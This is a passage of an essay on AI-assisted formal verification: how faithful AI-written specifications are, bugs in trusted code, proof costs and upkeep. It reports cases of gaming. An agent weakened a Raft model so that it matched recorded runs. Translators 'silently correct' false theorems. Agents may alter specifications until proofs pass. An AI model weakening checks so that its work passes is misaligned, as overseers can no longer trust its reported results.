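*SysMoBench* (2025), a benchmark by the same researchers, gives an AI model the source code of a real system and grades the TLA+ model it writes. Newer results, published in 2026 on the blog of SIGOPS, an association of operating systems researchers, cover eleven AI models and eleven systems, from a simple lock to distributed databases. Scores for syntax were close to 100%, but the leading AI models averaged about 46% for conformance, which measures whether the formal model behaves like the code. To test this, the team records runs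 of the real system and cuts them into single steps, each with a state before, an action and a state after. The formal model passes a step if its version of the action can lead from the first state to the second.

For example, Claude Sonnet's model of ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers, handled votes differently from the real program. ZooKeeper's servers elect a leader by sending each other votes, and each server keeps only the latest vote from each of the others. Claude's model kept every vote. If server A votes for B in one round and for C in the next, the model keeps both votes, so a candidate could win an election in the model that it would lose in reality.

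The same model also had a mistake in the opposite direction. When a server in round 1 receives a message from round 2, the real program moves to round 2 and then handles the message. The model could not handle such a message, so it never reached states that real servers enter in every election.

A safety rule is harder to prove when the model includes a behaviour the software doesn't have, and somebody who investigates the failed proof will probably find the mistake. Omitting a real behaviour makes the proof easier, because the model also leaves out any bug that depends on it.

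Newer AI systems do much better. In *Specula*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2026) graded formal models of five other systems, including the database MongoDB. A coding agent using Claude Opus 4.8 scored 70% for conformance without special help and 100% inside Specula, which repeatedly tests the formal model against recorded runs and repairs it.

Such repairs can go wrong, because a formal model that allows everything would match every recorded run. In Raft, each server keeps a log of changes and should delete its latest entries only if they conflict with new ones from the leader. While repairing a model of one Raft implementation, an agent made the model delete them whether or not they conflicted. The model then matched the recorded run, but a delayed message could erase an entry that the servers had already agreed on. Specula caught this because it also checks each repaired model against the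 rules of the protocol.

Even a 100% conformance score covers only the recorded steps. In one SysMoBench run, the recordings did not include one of a lock's operations, so the score for that operation was based on no evidence. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their models may still differ from the code in ways nobody has caught.

### When the specification differs from the intent

Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, gave AI systems deliberately false statements to translate into Lean. One was that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51. The correct value is 45, because 3^(x+2) = 9 × 3^x. An AI translator called Kimina produced a Lean theorem that was true:

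```lean
theorem step (x : ℕ) (h : 3^x = 5) : 3^(x+2) = 51
```

The symbol ℕ makes x a natural number (0, 1, 2 and so on). No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, since 3^1 is 3 and 3^2 is 9. Because no x meets the theorem's assumption, the theorem is true whatever it concludes. When the researchers gave Kimina the correct value of 45, it made x a real number, as it should have.

An AI system translating a false statement into Lean may turn it into a true one, which Cornish and colleagues call silent correction. They took 12,784 correct steps of mathematical reasoning, made a false version of each, and had AI systems translate both into Lean. If another AI model could then prove the translation of a false step, the translator had probably changed its meaning. All four specialised translators they tested did this often, and those best at translating correct steps did it most. Four general-purpose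 models did it much less, probably because developers train the specialised systems to produce statements that can be proved in Lean.

The test can't detect every change of meaning. A translator that turned every true step into 0 = 0 and every false one into 0 = 1 would get a perfect score.

Repairing errors until the code compiles can have a similar effect. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that translates students' proofs into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In the most common case, the student had made a small slip, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. The statement did not compile in Lean, so the system fixed the slip. If AI systems do the same when they translate programs, their formal models will be least accurate where the program has a bug.

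A correct informal statement can be mistranslated into a formal one. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of the theorem that a continuous function on a certain kind of set reaches a maximum, meaning that the value at one point is at least as large as the value at every other point. Swapping two words in the formal version weakens it to the claim that for every point, some point has a value at least as large. That is trivially true, because the two points can be the same.

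Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Compilation*, measured how often this happens. An agent using GPT-5.2 translated 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks into Lean. Of the 227 translations, 87.2% compiled, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. (Tolmach and Klaus quote 89.5% and 60.5%, apparently from an earlier version of the study.) Human reviewers examined all 67 translations that compiled but that the judges rejected, and agreed that 54 were wrong.

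Feedback from Lean caused most of the difference. Without any tools, 54 translations compiled and the judges accepted 45 of them. With Lean's error messages, 203 compiled and the judges accepted 127. The feedback nearly tripled the number of accepted translations, but almost half of the additional translations that compiled had the wrong meaning.

This problem may be shrinking quickly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did the same task without tools, and a single judge accepted 83% of each model's translations. A later review, also by AI models, found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 translations the judge rejected. Translating textbook mathematics still looks close to solved, although both models may have seen the public textbooks in training and nobody reviewed the translations the judge accepted.

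### Specifications for programs

Software requirements are usually less precise than theorems. In *Verus-SpecGym*, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026) had AI models write Verus specifications for 581 programming competition problems. Each specification defines which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. The researchers tested both parts on examples that should be accepted and examples that should be rejected. Many of the examples came from contestants' attempts to break each other's programs, so they covered unusual cases.

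The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 77.8% of the specifications right. GPT-5.3-Codex got 57.8% right, and it often wrote wrong specifications for problems it could solve. The researchers could compare 187 of its wrong specifications with ordinary programs it wrote for the same problems, and 153 of those programs were correct.

Their simplest example is a program that finds the first position of a number in a sorted array, or returns -1 if the number isn't there. In the array 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, the first 20 is at position 1. A specification can go wrong in four ways:

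| Mistake | Example | Effect on the proof |
|---|---|---|
| Assumes too much | No number occurs twice | Succeeds, but doesn't cover this array |
| Assumes too little | The array may be in any order | Fails for a search method that needs a sorted array |
| Requires too much | The result is never -1 | Fails for a correct program |
| Requires too little | Any position holding 20 will do | Succeeds for a program that returns position 3 |

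A specification that assumes too much or requires too little makes the proof easier, so an AI agent that keeps revising until the proof succeeds is likely to end up with one, even if it isn't trying to cheat. The theorem about 3^x is the extreme case, because its assumption excludes every input. The opposite mistakes, assuming too little or requiring too much, cause trouble straight away because nobody can finish the proof.

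*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined specifications that AI models had written for existing programs, along with the proofs that the programs meet them. Verus accepted 7,081 results, but only 42.3% passed all three of the researchers' checks on the specification. One specification, for a program that picks the shortest list from a collection, required the result to have the right length but not to come from the collection. A program given the lists [1, 2] and [3] could return [9] and still meet that specification.

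The 42.3% figure is probably too pessimistic. More than half of the failures occurred only because Verus could not prove that the specification matched a reference, which doesn't show that the two differ. About a quarter of all accepted results failed a test on specific examples, which is much stronger evidence of a mismatch. The study also used older models, such as GPT-4o. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so it isn't clear whether specifications for programs have improved as much as translations of textbook theorems.

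### Bugs in the trusted base

Ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library in Lean, and proved it correct. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing the result gives back the original.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes how a researcher had Claude attack the program in spring 2026. The researcher first deleted the theorems and documentation because Claude might give up if it knew the code was verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, completing 105,823,818 executions.

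| Part of the program | Covered by the proofs? | What Claude found |
|---|---|---|
| Compression and decompression | Yes | No memory errors |
| Reader for ZIP archives | No | A crash, because the reader believed a small file that claimed to be enormous |
| Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports every Lean program | No, the proofs assume it is correct | A memory error, because a size calculation wrapped around to a small number |

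Nothing had been proved about the archive reader, so the crash there is an ordinary bug in unverified code. The memory error is more serious because it affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time and could occur in any Lean program that used the faulty function.

The clean result for the verified part is encouraging but hard to attribute to the proofs. Lean rules out most memory errors in ordinary code, as other memory-safe languages do, and the tools in this test mainly looked for crashes and memory errors. The theorem about compressing and decompressing also covers only data that lean-zip itself compressed, whereas an attacker would supply a file made another way. The project has other proofs, but this theorem alone would not rule out mistakes on such files.

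In 2011, researchers testing C compilers with random programs found bugs in CompCert's unverified front end but none in its verified optimisation passes. So far, bugs in verified systems have mostly been found outside the proved part, which is a reason to keep fuzzing those systems, especially where verified code meets other code.

### Timing and faulty hardware

Some security problems fall outside the model. Most formal models, for example, describe what a program computes but not how long it takes. Suppose a program compares a guess with a secret code one character at a time and stops at the first difference. A proof can establish that the program meets its specification, which is to return "yes" exactly when the two are equal. But the program takes slightly longer when the guess has more correct characters before the first mistake, so its running time reveals information about the secret.

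Researchers can extend the model to record which instructions a program executes and which memory addresses it uses, then prove that two runs that differ only in the secret produce identical records. The proof still assumes that no instruction takes longer for some numbers than for others. That assumption was false in the case of the KyberSlash flaw.

Models also tend to leave out hardware faults. `read_at` checks that `i` is less than `n` and then reads position `i`. If a fault changes one bit of `i` between the check and the read, the program can read outside the array even though the proof is valid. A model could allow one such fault at any moment, but then the theorem would be false for ordinary code, and the programmer would have to add redundant checks.

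Timing matters a great deal for cryptography and much less for a program that reads a public image file. Hardware faults matter most for devices that an attacker can physically handle and for machines such as spacecraft, where radiation makes faults more common.

### Getting specifications from fuzz targets and standards

One reply to these problems is that a fuzz target can serve as the specification for a lot of software, as in Anthropic's no-crash proofs, so nobody needs to write a new one. Fuzzers also record which lines of code they reach, so a target that did nothing because it made an impossible assumption would probably stand out. This approach works well for libraries that process untrusted data, but it covers only the code each target calls. It doesn't help with secrecy or application-specific rules.

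Cryptographic algorithms and file formats have precise, public standards, but somebody has to translate each standard into a formal language and may get it wrong. Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) gives an example from the verified library libcrux.

The algorithm ML-KEM shortens numbers between 0 and 3328 to a few bits and later expands them again. To expand a number *y* of *d* bits, the standard multiplies it by 3329 / 2^d and rounds to the nearest whole number. In whole-number arithmetic, the result is

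(3329 × *y* + 2^(d−1)) / 2^d, rounded down.

Adding half the divisor before dividing rounds the result correctly. The specification instead added 1664, which is half of 3329, rounded down. That constant belongs in the formula for shortening numbers, where the divisor is 3329. With *d* = 1, the standard expands 0 to 0 and 1 to 1665, but the specification expanded them to 832 and 2496.

The program itself was correct, so a proof that it matched the specification should have failed. Nobody noticed the mismatch because the build settings accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. Symbolic Software is in a public dispute with the library's developer, but anyone can check this arithmetic. The developer had just written in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi, who runs Symbolic Software, counts four of the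 13 flaws in the two libraries as mistakes in specifications or proofs.

Running the specification on the standard's official test data, as Microsoft does for SymCrypt, would very likely have exposed this mistake. The risk of a wrong specification is therefore small for algorithms with official test data and many independent implementations, provided that somebody runs the tests and checks the proofs.

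### Better models

Tolmach and Klaus recommend replacing AI-written models with mechanical translation, such as Aeneas does for Rust. Ideally, somebody also proves the translator correct, as the CompCert team did for its compiler. Fixing a faulty translation rule once corrects every translation that uses it, whereas a language model may make a different mistake each time.

A translator that has not been proved correct is part of the trusted base. Kobeissi (2026) found in *Verification Facade* that hax, a tool that translates part of Rust into the language F\*, does not always preserve the program's meaning.

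Integer overflow is one case where the model can differ from the software that users run. When a Rust program adds two numbers and the sum is too large for its type, a test build normally stops with an error, but a release build continues with a wrapped-around result, so 200 + 100 gives 44 for 8-bit numbers. According to Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* (2026), hax models the test build, while users run the release build. The proof still holds for the release build if every caller keeps the numbers small enough. Symbolic Software also confirms that hax works as intended for simple code with bounded loops, which describes a large part of cryptography.

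Anthropic and Google DeepMind avoided source translators by proving properties of machine code, so they depended on models of processors. A processor model suits testing because it can run the same instructions as a real chip on millions of random inputs, and any difference is a mistake. The same few models serve every program compiled for that processor, so careful testing is worth the effort. The bug that the xv6 team found in its processor model suggests that such testing isn't yet thorough enough. Tests also can't prove a model right, and chips may behave differently from it in rare situations.

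Andrews and Zhang tested their Lean copies of Python's functions in the same way. This method works well for a function that takes an input and returns an output. Distributed systems are harder to test this way because the result also depends on the order of messages and on which machines fail. Models of these systems also have to omit most details to stay manageable. Mechanical translation can't decide which details are safe to omit, so people or AI agents have to choose, and checking against recorded runs can reveal only some of their mistakes.

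How well premise 4 holds therefore depends on the software:

| Type of software | Source of the specification | Main remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| File readers and compression libraries | Fuzz targets | Uses of the library that the target doesn't include |
| Cryptographic algorithms | Published standards and test data | Timing leaks |
| Secure messaging protocols | Years of research on the design | Whether the assumed attacker is realistic |
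| Operating system kernels | Written by the project team | Whether a long specification matches what users need |
| Distributed databases | Protocol papers, plus rules that people infer from the code | Rare orders of events that the model omits |
| Business applications | Usually nothing precise | What the customer actually wants |

For file readers and cryptographic algorithms, the remaining work looks small compared with the proof writing that AI has taken over. At the other extreme, working out precisely what a business application should do may take more effort than writing it, and making proofs easier to write doesn't reduce that effort.

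### Who reviews a specification that AI wrote

Reading the specification is the usual answer to these worries. This is easy for a theorem that a program never crashes, but harder for stronger properties. seL4's specification has 4,900 lines for about 8,700 lines of C, and the Signal proofs leave people about 26,000 lines to review. Even a short specification can be hard to check, because one wrong symbol can change the meaning of a formula.

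Experts sometimes disagree about what formulas mean. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, pairs of human reviewers agreed on 76% to 91% of translations in one sample. One of the textbook statements was about sets of matrices that contain the inverse of each member, and its conclusion was that such a set contains the identity matrix. If a matrix has no inverse, Lean's mathematical library defines its inverse as the zero matrix. The set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets the conditions but lacks the identity matrix, so the translated theorem is false. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 points out of 10.

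An AI judge is cheaper but misses some errors. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own Verus specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that contained a demonstrable error. Zhang and colleagues required two AI judges from different companies to agree, and their verdicts matched the human majority on 54 of 59 translations.

Even a good judge's rejections become less reliable as the specifications improve. Suppose a judge rejects 10% of good specifications and accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30 out of 100 are bad, it rejects 27 bad ones and 7 good ones, so 79% of its rejections are correct. If one in 100 is bad, only about 8% of its rejections are correct, and people who check them will spend most of their time on false alarms. In that case, only about one in 900 of the specifications it accepts would be bad, but that assumes the judge catches rare, subtle mistakes as reliably as common ones, which is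 doubtful.

Proof tools can help with the review. Two AI models can write the specification independently, and a prover can then try to show that the two versions are equivalent. Lean proved equivalence for nine pairs of translations that GPT-5.2 had graded differently, so at least one grade in each pair was wrong. If the versions differ, a person can examine the specific difference. However, two models may make the same mistake, especially if they were trained on the same texts.

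Comparing an AI-written specification with one written by people is also an imperfect check, because the human-written one may be wrong. Wang and colleagues reviewed 61 suspicious reference specifications from their 762 tasks and found probable defects in 36. After they repaired one of these, 10 of the 11 AI-written specifications that had failed to match the original were equivalent to the repaired version.

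Testing a specification on examples is probably the most practical check. Wang and colleagues deliberately altered 943 specifications, and their tests caught 82% of the changes. The tests caught nearly all the added assumptions about inputs, but only 80% of the weakened requirements on outputs. Tests also need examples that the specification should reject. When Agarwal and colleagues used only examples the specification should accept, GPT-5.3-Codex's score rose from 58% to 77%.

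Examples also let people who can't read a formal language take part in the review. A tool could search for surprising results that the specification allows and show them to whoever asked for the program. A customer who doesn't know Verus could still see that [9] is wrong when the only lists to choose from are [1, 2] and [3].

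## What a proof costs now, and who keeps it up to date

People still have to review specifications, but AI agents now do most of the other work of a proof. That work is paid for as computing, so Premise 2 can be checked against current prices. Premise 5 depends on what happens after a proof is paid for, when the code changes and its users have to decide whether they care about the proof.

### Tokens and working days

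AI companies charge by the token, and a proof's length gives little idea of how many tokens it took. Fang and Xiong's agent used about 21 million tokens to write 1,859 lines of Rocq, or roughly 11,000 per line, because an agent keeps rereading its files and the checker's output. At that rate, one of Claude's typical 600,000-line proofs about a library would have taken nearly 7 billion tokens. The true number is probably far lower, since much of a machine-code proof is repetitive. But Keles credits Claude with writing a billion lines of Rocq in that project, while the figure usually reported is 180 million. If both numbers are right, the cost includes more than four discarded lines for each one the agents kept.

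Anthropic and Theorem found that a newer model needed roughly 40% fewer tokens than an older one, and that letting agents share their work saved 17%. If the two savings are independent, the same proof would take about half as many tokens (0.60 × 0.83 ≈ 0.50). Sharing presumably helps because every program in the study contains the same C library and start-up code. Checking a finished proof uses ordinary computing time and no tokens, but everyone who wants to confirm the result independently has to repeat the check.

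Working days are easier to compare with the older projects.

| Work | By hand | With AI | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the Move language's borrow checker, in Lean | 5–6 months (estimated) | 27 working days | 4 to 5 times |
| Monad's theorem about fees, in Rocq | 4 person-weeks | under 5% of the work (a guess) | over 20 times |
| Textbook translation from Rocq to Lean | 2.75 person-years (estimated) | 15 hours of a person's time | 350 times |
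| What the start-up &Truth promises | months or years | hours or minutes | 10,000 times |

The first row comes from Lean's June presentation. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for blockchain programs, in 39,000 lines. The borrow checker rejects programs that misuse references to data. Claude repaired proofs and handled the routine cases, but a person still had to devise new proof strategies, and the reasoning about function calls alone took two days. The second row comes from *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, in which Category Labs says its engineers "would not be surprised" if agents now did over 95% of the work.

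No row of the table compares two measured times. The time by hand is an estimate in the first and third rows, the AI's performance is a guess in the second, and the last row has no measurement at all. *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification* (Kim, 2026) reports that &Truth expects a 100-fold gain from AI in general and another 100-fold from its own tools, or 10,000-fold in total, and that its announcement gave no benchmark results. The most careful experiment in the table, which found a gain of 4 or 5 times, comes from Sergey, a co-founder of &Truth and its chief science officer. Models have improved since the Move experiment, but hardly enough to make up the difference between 5 and 10,000.

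A single researcher can now produce a large formal proof without a research budget. *A Summer with Claude and Relative Arbitrage* (Traytel, 2026) describes asking Claude to formalise a recent result in financial mathematics, a subject Traytel admits to being clueless about. The proof took three weeks and more than 100,000 lines of Isabelle. Traytel used a personal subscription and mostly contributed encouragement and the occasional suggestion. Subscriptions have fixed prices and usage limits, so this example shows what a customer pays, not what the computing costs. It also comes from mathematics rather than software, and Claude had a published proof to follow.

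### OpenSSL at $14 a package

Theorem estimates that proving OpenSSL once would cost about $220,000. OpenSSL has roughly half a million lines of C, so this is about 44 cents a line, compared with $362 a line for seL4. The gap is less impressive than it looks, because seL4's proof covers everything the kernel is supposed to do, whereas the AI-written proofs about existing libraries have mostly shown that programs don't crash. The OpenSSL figure is also a forecast, while the seL4 figure comes from a finished project.

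Nearly 16,000 packages depend on OpenSSL. Dividing the bill among them gives

$220,000 / 16,000 ≈ $14 each.

This works only if all of them can use the same proof. Proof reuse means proving a library once, summarising the result as a contract, and relying on that contract in other proofs without re-examining the library's code. For `read_at`, the contract would be its specification, so a proof about a program that calls `read_at` could skip the function's instructions.

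But a proof of the program itself would still have to show that it always passes the array's true length, as the contract requires. The $14 covers only each package's share of a proof about OpenSSL, and the package's own code remains unproved.

Proofs are also harder to reuse for machine code than for source code. A compiler often copies a small function into each place that calls it and optimises every copy differently, so there is no single `read_at` to prove things about. Leip says Zellic and V12 are working towards a reusable workflow on x86 and glibc, the combination most Linux users run. Working on machine code also lets the same framework cover programs from many compilers and languages.

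Somebody then has to collect the money. If the projects behind only 100 of the 16,000 packages contributed, each would owe $2,200, and the other 15,900 would benefit without paying.

### $134 million for the Nix collection

Theorem's larger estimate is for Nix, a system for building and installing software whose public collection has more than 100,000 packages. Theorem expects that by the end of 2027, covering 95% of the machine code in the collection would cost about $134 million. That averages at most $1,340 per package, but because the target is a share of machine code, a few very large programs such as web browsers count for more than thousands of small ones.

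The projection relies on a trend in which the ability of AI to verify software doubles every two months. Fourteen months, roughly the time from Anthropic's and Theorem's announcement to the end of 2027, would bring seven doublings, and 2⁷ = 128. If the whole of that gain turns up as a lower price, then $134 million at the end of 2027 is equivalent to

$134 million × 128 ≈ $17 billion

at the prices of late 2026. So nearly all of the affordability comes from progress that hasn't happened yet.

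Theorem derived the trend from seven models released over about four months. At one doubling every two months, that is a fourfold improvement, which the projection extends to 128-fold over a period three and a half times as long. Theorem also sells verification, so it has a reason to favor the steeper of two plausible curves.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, provides an independent trend for comparison. It tracks the length of task, measured in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months. Their tasks are mostly software work rather than proofs, and being able to complete longer tasks doesn't necessarily make the work cheaper, so this is only a rough guide to how fast such curves tend to rise. The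 table shows how much the Nix figure depends on the choice of trend.

| Time to double | Gain over 14 months | Price at the end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months (Theorem) | 128-fold | $134 million |
| 3 months | 25-fold | $680 million |
| 3.6 months (METR's trend) | 15-fold | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | 5-fold | $3.4 billion |

Even the last of these might be worth paying for software that much of the world runs on. For comparison, Nethermind's *Formal Verification and the Economics of Correctness* puts the loss from one exploit of the cryptocurrency exchange Balancer at roughly $128 million. But many of the largest programs in the collection run several threads at once, and the formal model behind Anthropic's proofs has only one. A cheaper prover won't remove that limit; somebody has to build a better model.

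### A much higher estimate from older proofs

*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* reaches very different numbers by scaling up from seL4. It takes 20 person-years for 10,000 lines of code as its reference and assumes that effort grows with the square of the code's size. With an AI speed-up of *s*, verifying *n* lines would take

20 × (*n* / 10,000)² / *s* person-years.

Here is what the formula gives for four of the candidates it proposes:

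| Software | Lines of code | No AI | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firecracker, which runs virtual machines at Amazon | 50,000 | 500 | 50 | 5 |
| zlib | 55,000 | 605 | 61 | 6 |
| curl's library | 149,000 | 4,440 | 444 | 44 |
| SQLite | 156,000 | 4,867 | 487 | 49 |

For half a million lines, about the size of OpenSSL, the formula gives 50,000 person-years without AI. Theorem's estimate of $220,000 would pay one good engineer for about a year, so the two estimates differ by a factor of around 50,000.

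Part of the gap comes from the older estimate's age. The most plausible speed-up in that estimate was 3 to 10 times over the next few years, which looks much too cautious after Claude's proofs about 123 libraries. The line count also matters a lot because the formula squares it. Using Lim and colleagues' count of 17,445 lines for zlib, instead of the estimate's 55,000, cuts the answer from 605 person-years to 61.

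seL4's square law comes from proofs of functional correctness, whose specifications grow with the code. The statement "this program always exits normally" stays the same length however large the program is, which is the main reason not to apply the law to proofs of it. Intermediate lemmas may still get longer, and nobody has published enough data on AI-written proofs to say how fast. The formula is best read as an estimate for stronger theorems, which could remain expensive to prove.

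### What a change to the code breaks

These figures are all for proving software once. Proof repair means updating a proof after the program changes, and the amount of repair needed depends on what changed.

Suppose that the developers of `read_at` recompile it with a newer compiler, which computes the address of `a[i]` in one instruction instead of two:

```
    sh2add a0, a2, a0        # address of a[i], in one step
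    lw     a0, 0(a0)         # load the number stored there
```

If a compiler's output changes while the C code and specification stay the same, a proof about the C code needs no repair, but a proof about the machine code fails where it relies on the old instructions. The repair can be easy when the change is small, but a new compiler version can alter code throughout a program. Proofs that avoid trusting the compiler have to be updated each time its output changes.

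If the developers decide that a position past the end should return the last number in the array instead of the fallback, the specification changes too. Every proof about a caller that relied on the fallback breaks. The change also creates a new problem, because an empty array has no last number, and a careless programmer would write code that reads position −1. Whoever repairs the proof gets stuck on `n = 0` and finds the bug, so some of the repair work serves the same purpose as a good test suite.

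Invariants make the cost hard to predict. On seL4, a change to under 5% of the code took 17% as much work as the original proof. HACL\*, the verified cryptography library, has a better record. Cryspen reports that in nine years of use, HACL\*'s developers twice found mistakes in the high-level specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more commonly found bugs in the 1,800 lines of unverified C that connect the library to particular machines, which is little more than 1% of the 135,000 lines that the project generates. However, Cryspen does not report how many hours the fixes took, and cryptographic algorithms are among the most stable kinds of software.

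Software under active development can change quickly. Curl, for example, merged about 200 bug fixes in a little over three weeks this year. In *The Growing Use of Formal Verification in Software Security Audits* (2026), the security firm Least Authority explains that it rarely attempts a complete proof for its clients because the code is usually at an early stage and changes often, the specification may be incomplete, and an engagement lasts a few weeks. Instead, it uses tools such as Lean to find possible violations, which people then trace back to the real code.

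Theorem's price for OpenSSL allows a rough calculation of upkeep. If the project made a release every month and each release meant redoing 10% of the proof (both figures are invented), upkeep at a constant price would cost $22,000 a month, or $264,000 in the first year, which is more than the original proof. If the price instead halved every two months, in line with Theorem's trend, the same twelve repairs would cost about $52,000, or about a quarter of the price of the original proof.

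AI seems suited to repairing proofs because the old proof serves as a template and the checker shows where it broke. Claude handled this work in Sergey's project, and Microsoft uses agents for it on SymCrypt. But the AI-written proofs about open-source libraries are only about six weeks old, and it will take years to learn how hard such proofs are to maintain. They also run to hundreds of thousands of lines that no person has read, so if the agents fail, people can't realistically take over the repairs and would have to pay for a new proof.

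Repairing proofs reintroduces the problem of altered specifications. While the code is unchanged, a project can freeze the statement to be proved and reject a proof of anything else. When a feature changes, the statement may have to change too, and an agent facing a failed proof can edit the code, the proof or the statement. Choosing the right edit requires knowing why the feature changed. A person therefore has to revisit the specification whenever a change affects what the program does, rather than only how it does it.

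### Why people might not use verified code

Maintainers' time is often the scarcest resource in an open-source project. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, which describes its free scanning service, acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed by the reports they receive. Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, describe a trial in which GitHub and Microsoft reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects, which still left each project with about 16. If a proof requires patches to the code first, maintainers have to handle those patches too.

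Some maintainers are also wary of any AI-written code, and understandably wouldn't want 600,000 lines of AI-written proof in their project. Somebody else can store the proof instead, and anyone can run the checker on it. The maintainers would only need to agree that the specification describes their library, which they can judge better than anybody else. This arrangement works less well when the proof fails on the next release and the outside party wants the code changed.

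Replacing existing software with a verified version also meets practical obstacles. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives several examples. miTLS offered a different set of functions from OpenSSL, so each program would have needed rewriting to use it. HACL\* produced code that didn't match Firefox's style, which complicated its adoption. Code compiled with CompCert can run slower than code from other compilers, because nobody has verified the most aggressive optimisations those compilers use.

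Speed may turn out to be the easiest of these to fix. Verified Garbage (2026) is an experimental cryptography library that language models wrote entirely in assembly, for six kinds of processor. Lean proofs cover every algorithm, showing that the code computes the right result and that its running time doesn't depend on secret data. The developers argue that they can let the models try any optimisation, because a wrong one would fail its proof. They report exceptional performance in benchmarks against OpenSSL and Amazon's library. They ran these tests themselves, and the library's name suggests that it isn't ready to be relied on, but the results do weaken the old assumption that verified code is slower. Engineers at Amazon likewise found that proofs gave them the confidence to attempt optimisations they would otherwise have thought too risky.

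Runtime Verification's *AI is making software harder to secure* (2026) observes that aerospace, nuclear power and medical devices came to formal methods through regulation, and expects other software to follow for economic reasons. Regulation can make proofs more or less attractive. Since 2011, a supplement to the aviation software standard DO-178C has let developers replace some tests with proofs, so savings on testing can cover the cost of a proof. Cryptography sold to the US government must pass FIPS 140-3 validation, and a proof doesn't exempt a library from it. A company that already has a certificate may have to go through certification again if it switches to better code.

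Large concurrent systems are the hardest to verify, however willing their maintainers are. The multicore version of seL4 remains unverified, partly because there are no good methods for reasoning about it. *OevIT Vorstudien Los 1 Software* (2026), a study for Cyberagentur, the German government's cybersecurity research agency, concludes that how to scale verification to a whole system, from the kernel and its drivers up to the applications, is still an open question. It also concludes that formal verification has never reached broad industrial use.

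### Who pays

According to Nethermind, which discloses that it sells proofs for blockchain systems, proving most software correct is not cheaper than living with the uncertainty. The exceptions tend to come from organisations that both pay for the proof and suffer from the bugs. Amazon, for instance, runs automated reasoning on every deployment of its storage service S3.

Open-source libraries have no such owner, so the money has to come from governments, charities or companies with some other motive. DARPA, the US defence research agency, has an interest in this work. Its Rob McHenry argued last year, as quoted by Runtime Verification, that formal methods combined with language models could "virtually eliminate software vulnerabilities" in critical infrastructure. The OpenAI Foundation plans to commit up to billions of dollars to protecting society against the misuse of AI, and some of that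 could go to proofs.

Private investors are also funding verification. &Truth's $70 million is a little over half of Theorem's price for the Nix collection, and &Truth plans to release its basic libraries as open source. VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship* reports that Theorem raised $6 million and claims to reduce years of work to weeks or days. Theorem has also offered some verification for free. Free proofs are useful to whoever gets them and are good advertising, but they don't settle who pays to repair the proofs after the next release, and a start-up may lose interest in a library long before people stop using it.

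*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* suggests that funders start with widely used projects of under 200,000 lines, with a concrete plan for getting the verified code adopted. At current prices, proving the code is becoming cheaper than getting it adopted, which weakens the paper's case for small projects and strengthens its case for an adoption plan.

### Memory-safe languages and isolation

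Proofs also compete with other ways of removing or containing the same flaws. Rewriting a program in a memory-safe language such as Rust rules out most memory errors, and the compiler rechecks this with every build, so there is no separate proof to maintain. AI has made rewriting cheap as well. Using AI agents to rewrite curl in Rust reportedly cost $8,600 for 185,000 lines of C, or about 5 cents a line, roughly a ninth of Theorem's forecast for OpenSSL.

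The comparison isn't quite fair to either approach. The Rust copy of curl came with no proof that it behaves like the original, and it was out of date by the time the agents had finished. Users have to switch to it, whereas a proof about the existing library requires no change from them. A Rust program also stops with an error if it tries to read outside an array, which protects the data but can take a server down. A proof that the program never crashes would rule this out. These objections mostly don't apply to new projects, where writing the code in a memory-safe language looks more worthwhile than writing it in C and proving it safe.

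Isolation leaves the flaw in place and limits the damage. The program runs a risky component in a compartment that can't reach the rest of the program's memory, so an attacker who takes over the component gains only what is inside. Since 2021, Firefox has done this with several libraries, including libexpat, where Claude found a buffer overflow while trying to prove the library safe. Isolation slows the program somewhat and takes some engineering, but nobody has to specify what the library does, and a new release can go into the same compartment as the old one.

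Isolating unverified code in a compartment only protects the rest of the system if the compartment holds, so the barrier is a good target for proof. It is usually much smaller than the code behind it and changes less often. The best-known example is seL4, which kept attackers inside a Linux system. An organisation with a limited budget would probably prevent more harm by isolating a million lines of unverified code behind a proven barrier than by spending the same money on proofs about a small part of that code.

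Isolation does little for a component that handles secrets itself. An attacker who controls an isolated image decoder can show the user a false picture, but one who controls the encryption library has the keys. Rust helps with such a library only by preventing memory errors, and a cipher with an arithmetic mistake still compiles. For this kind of code, there is no cheap alternative to a proof.
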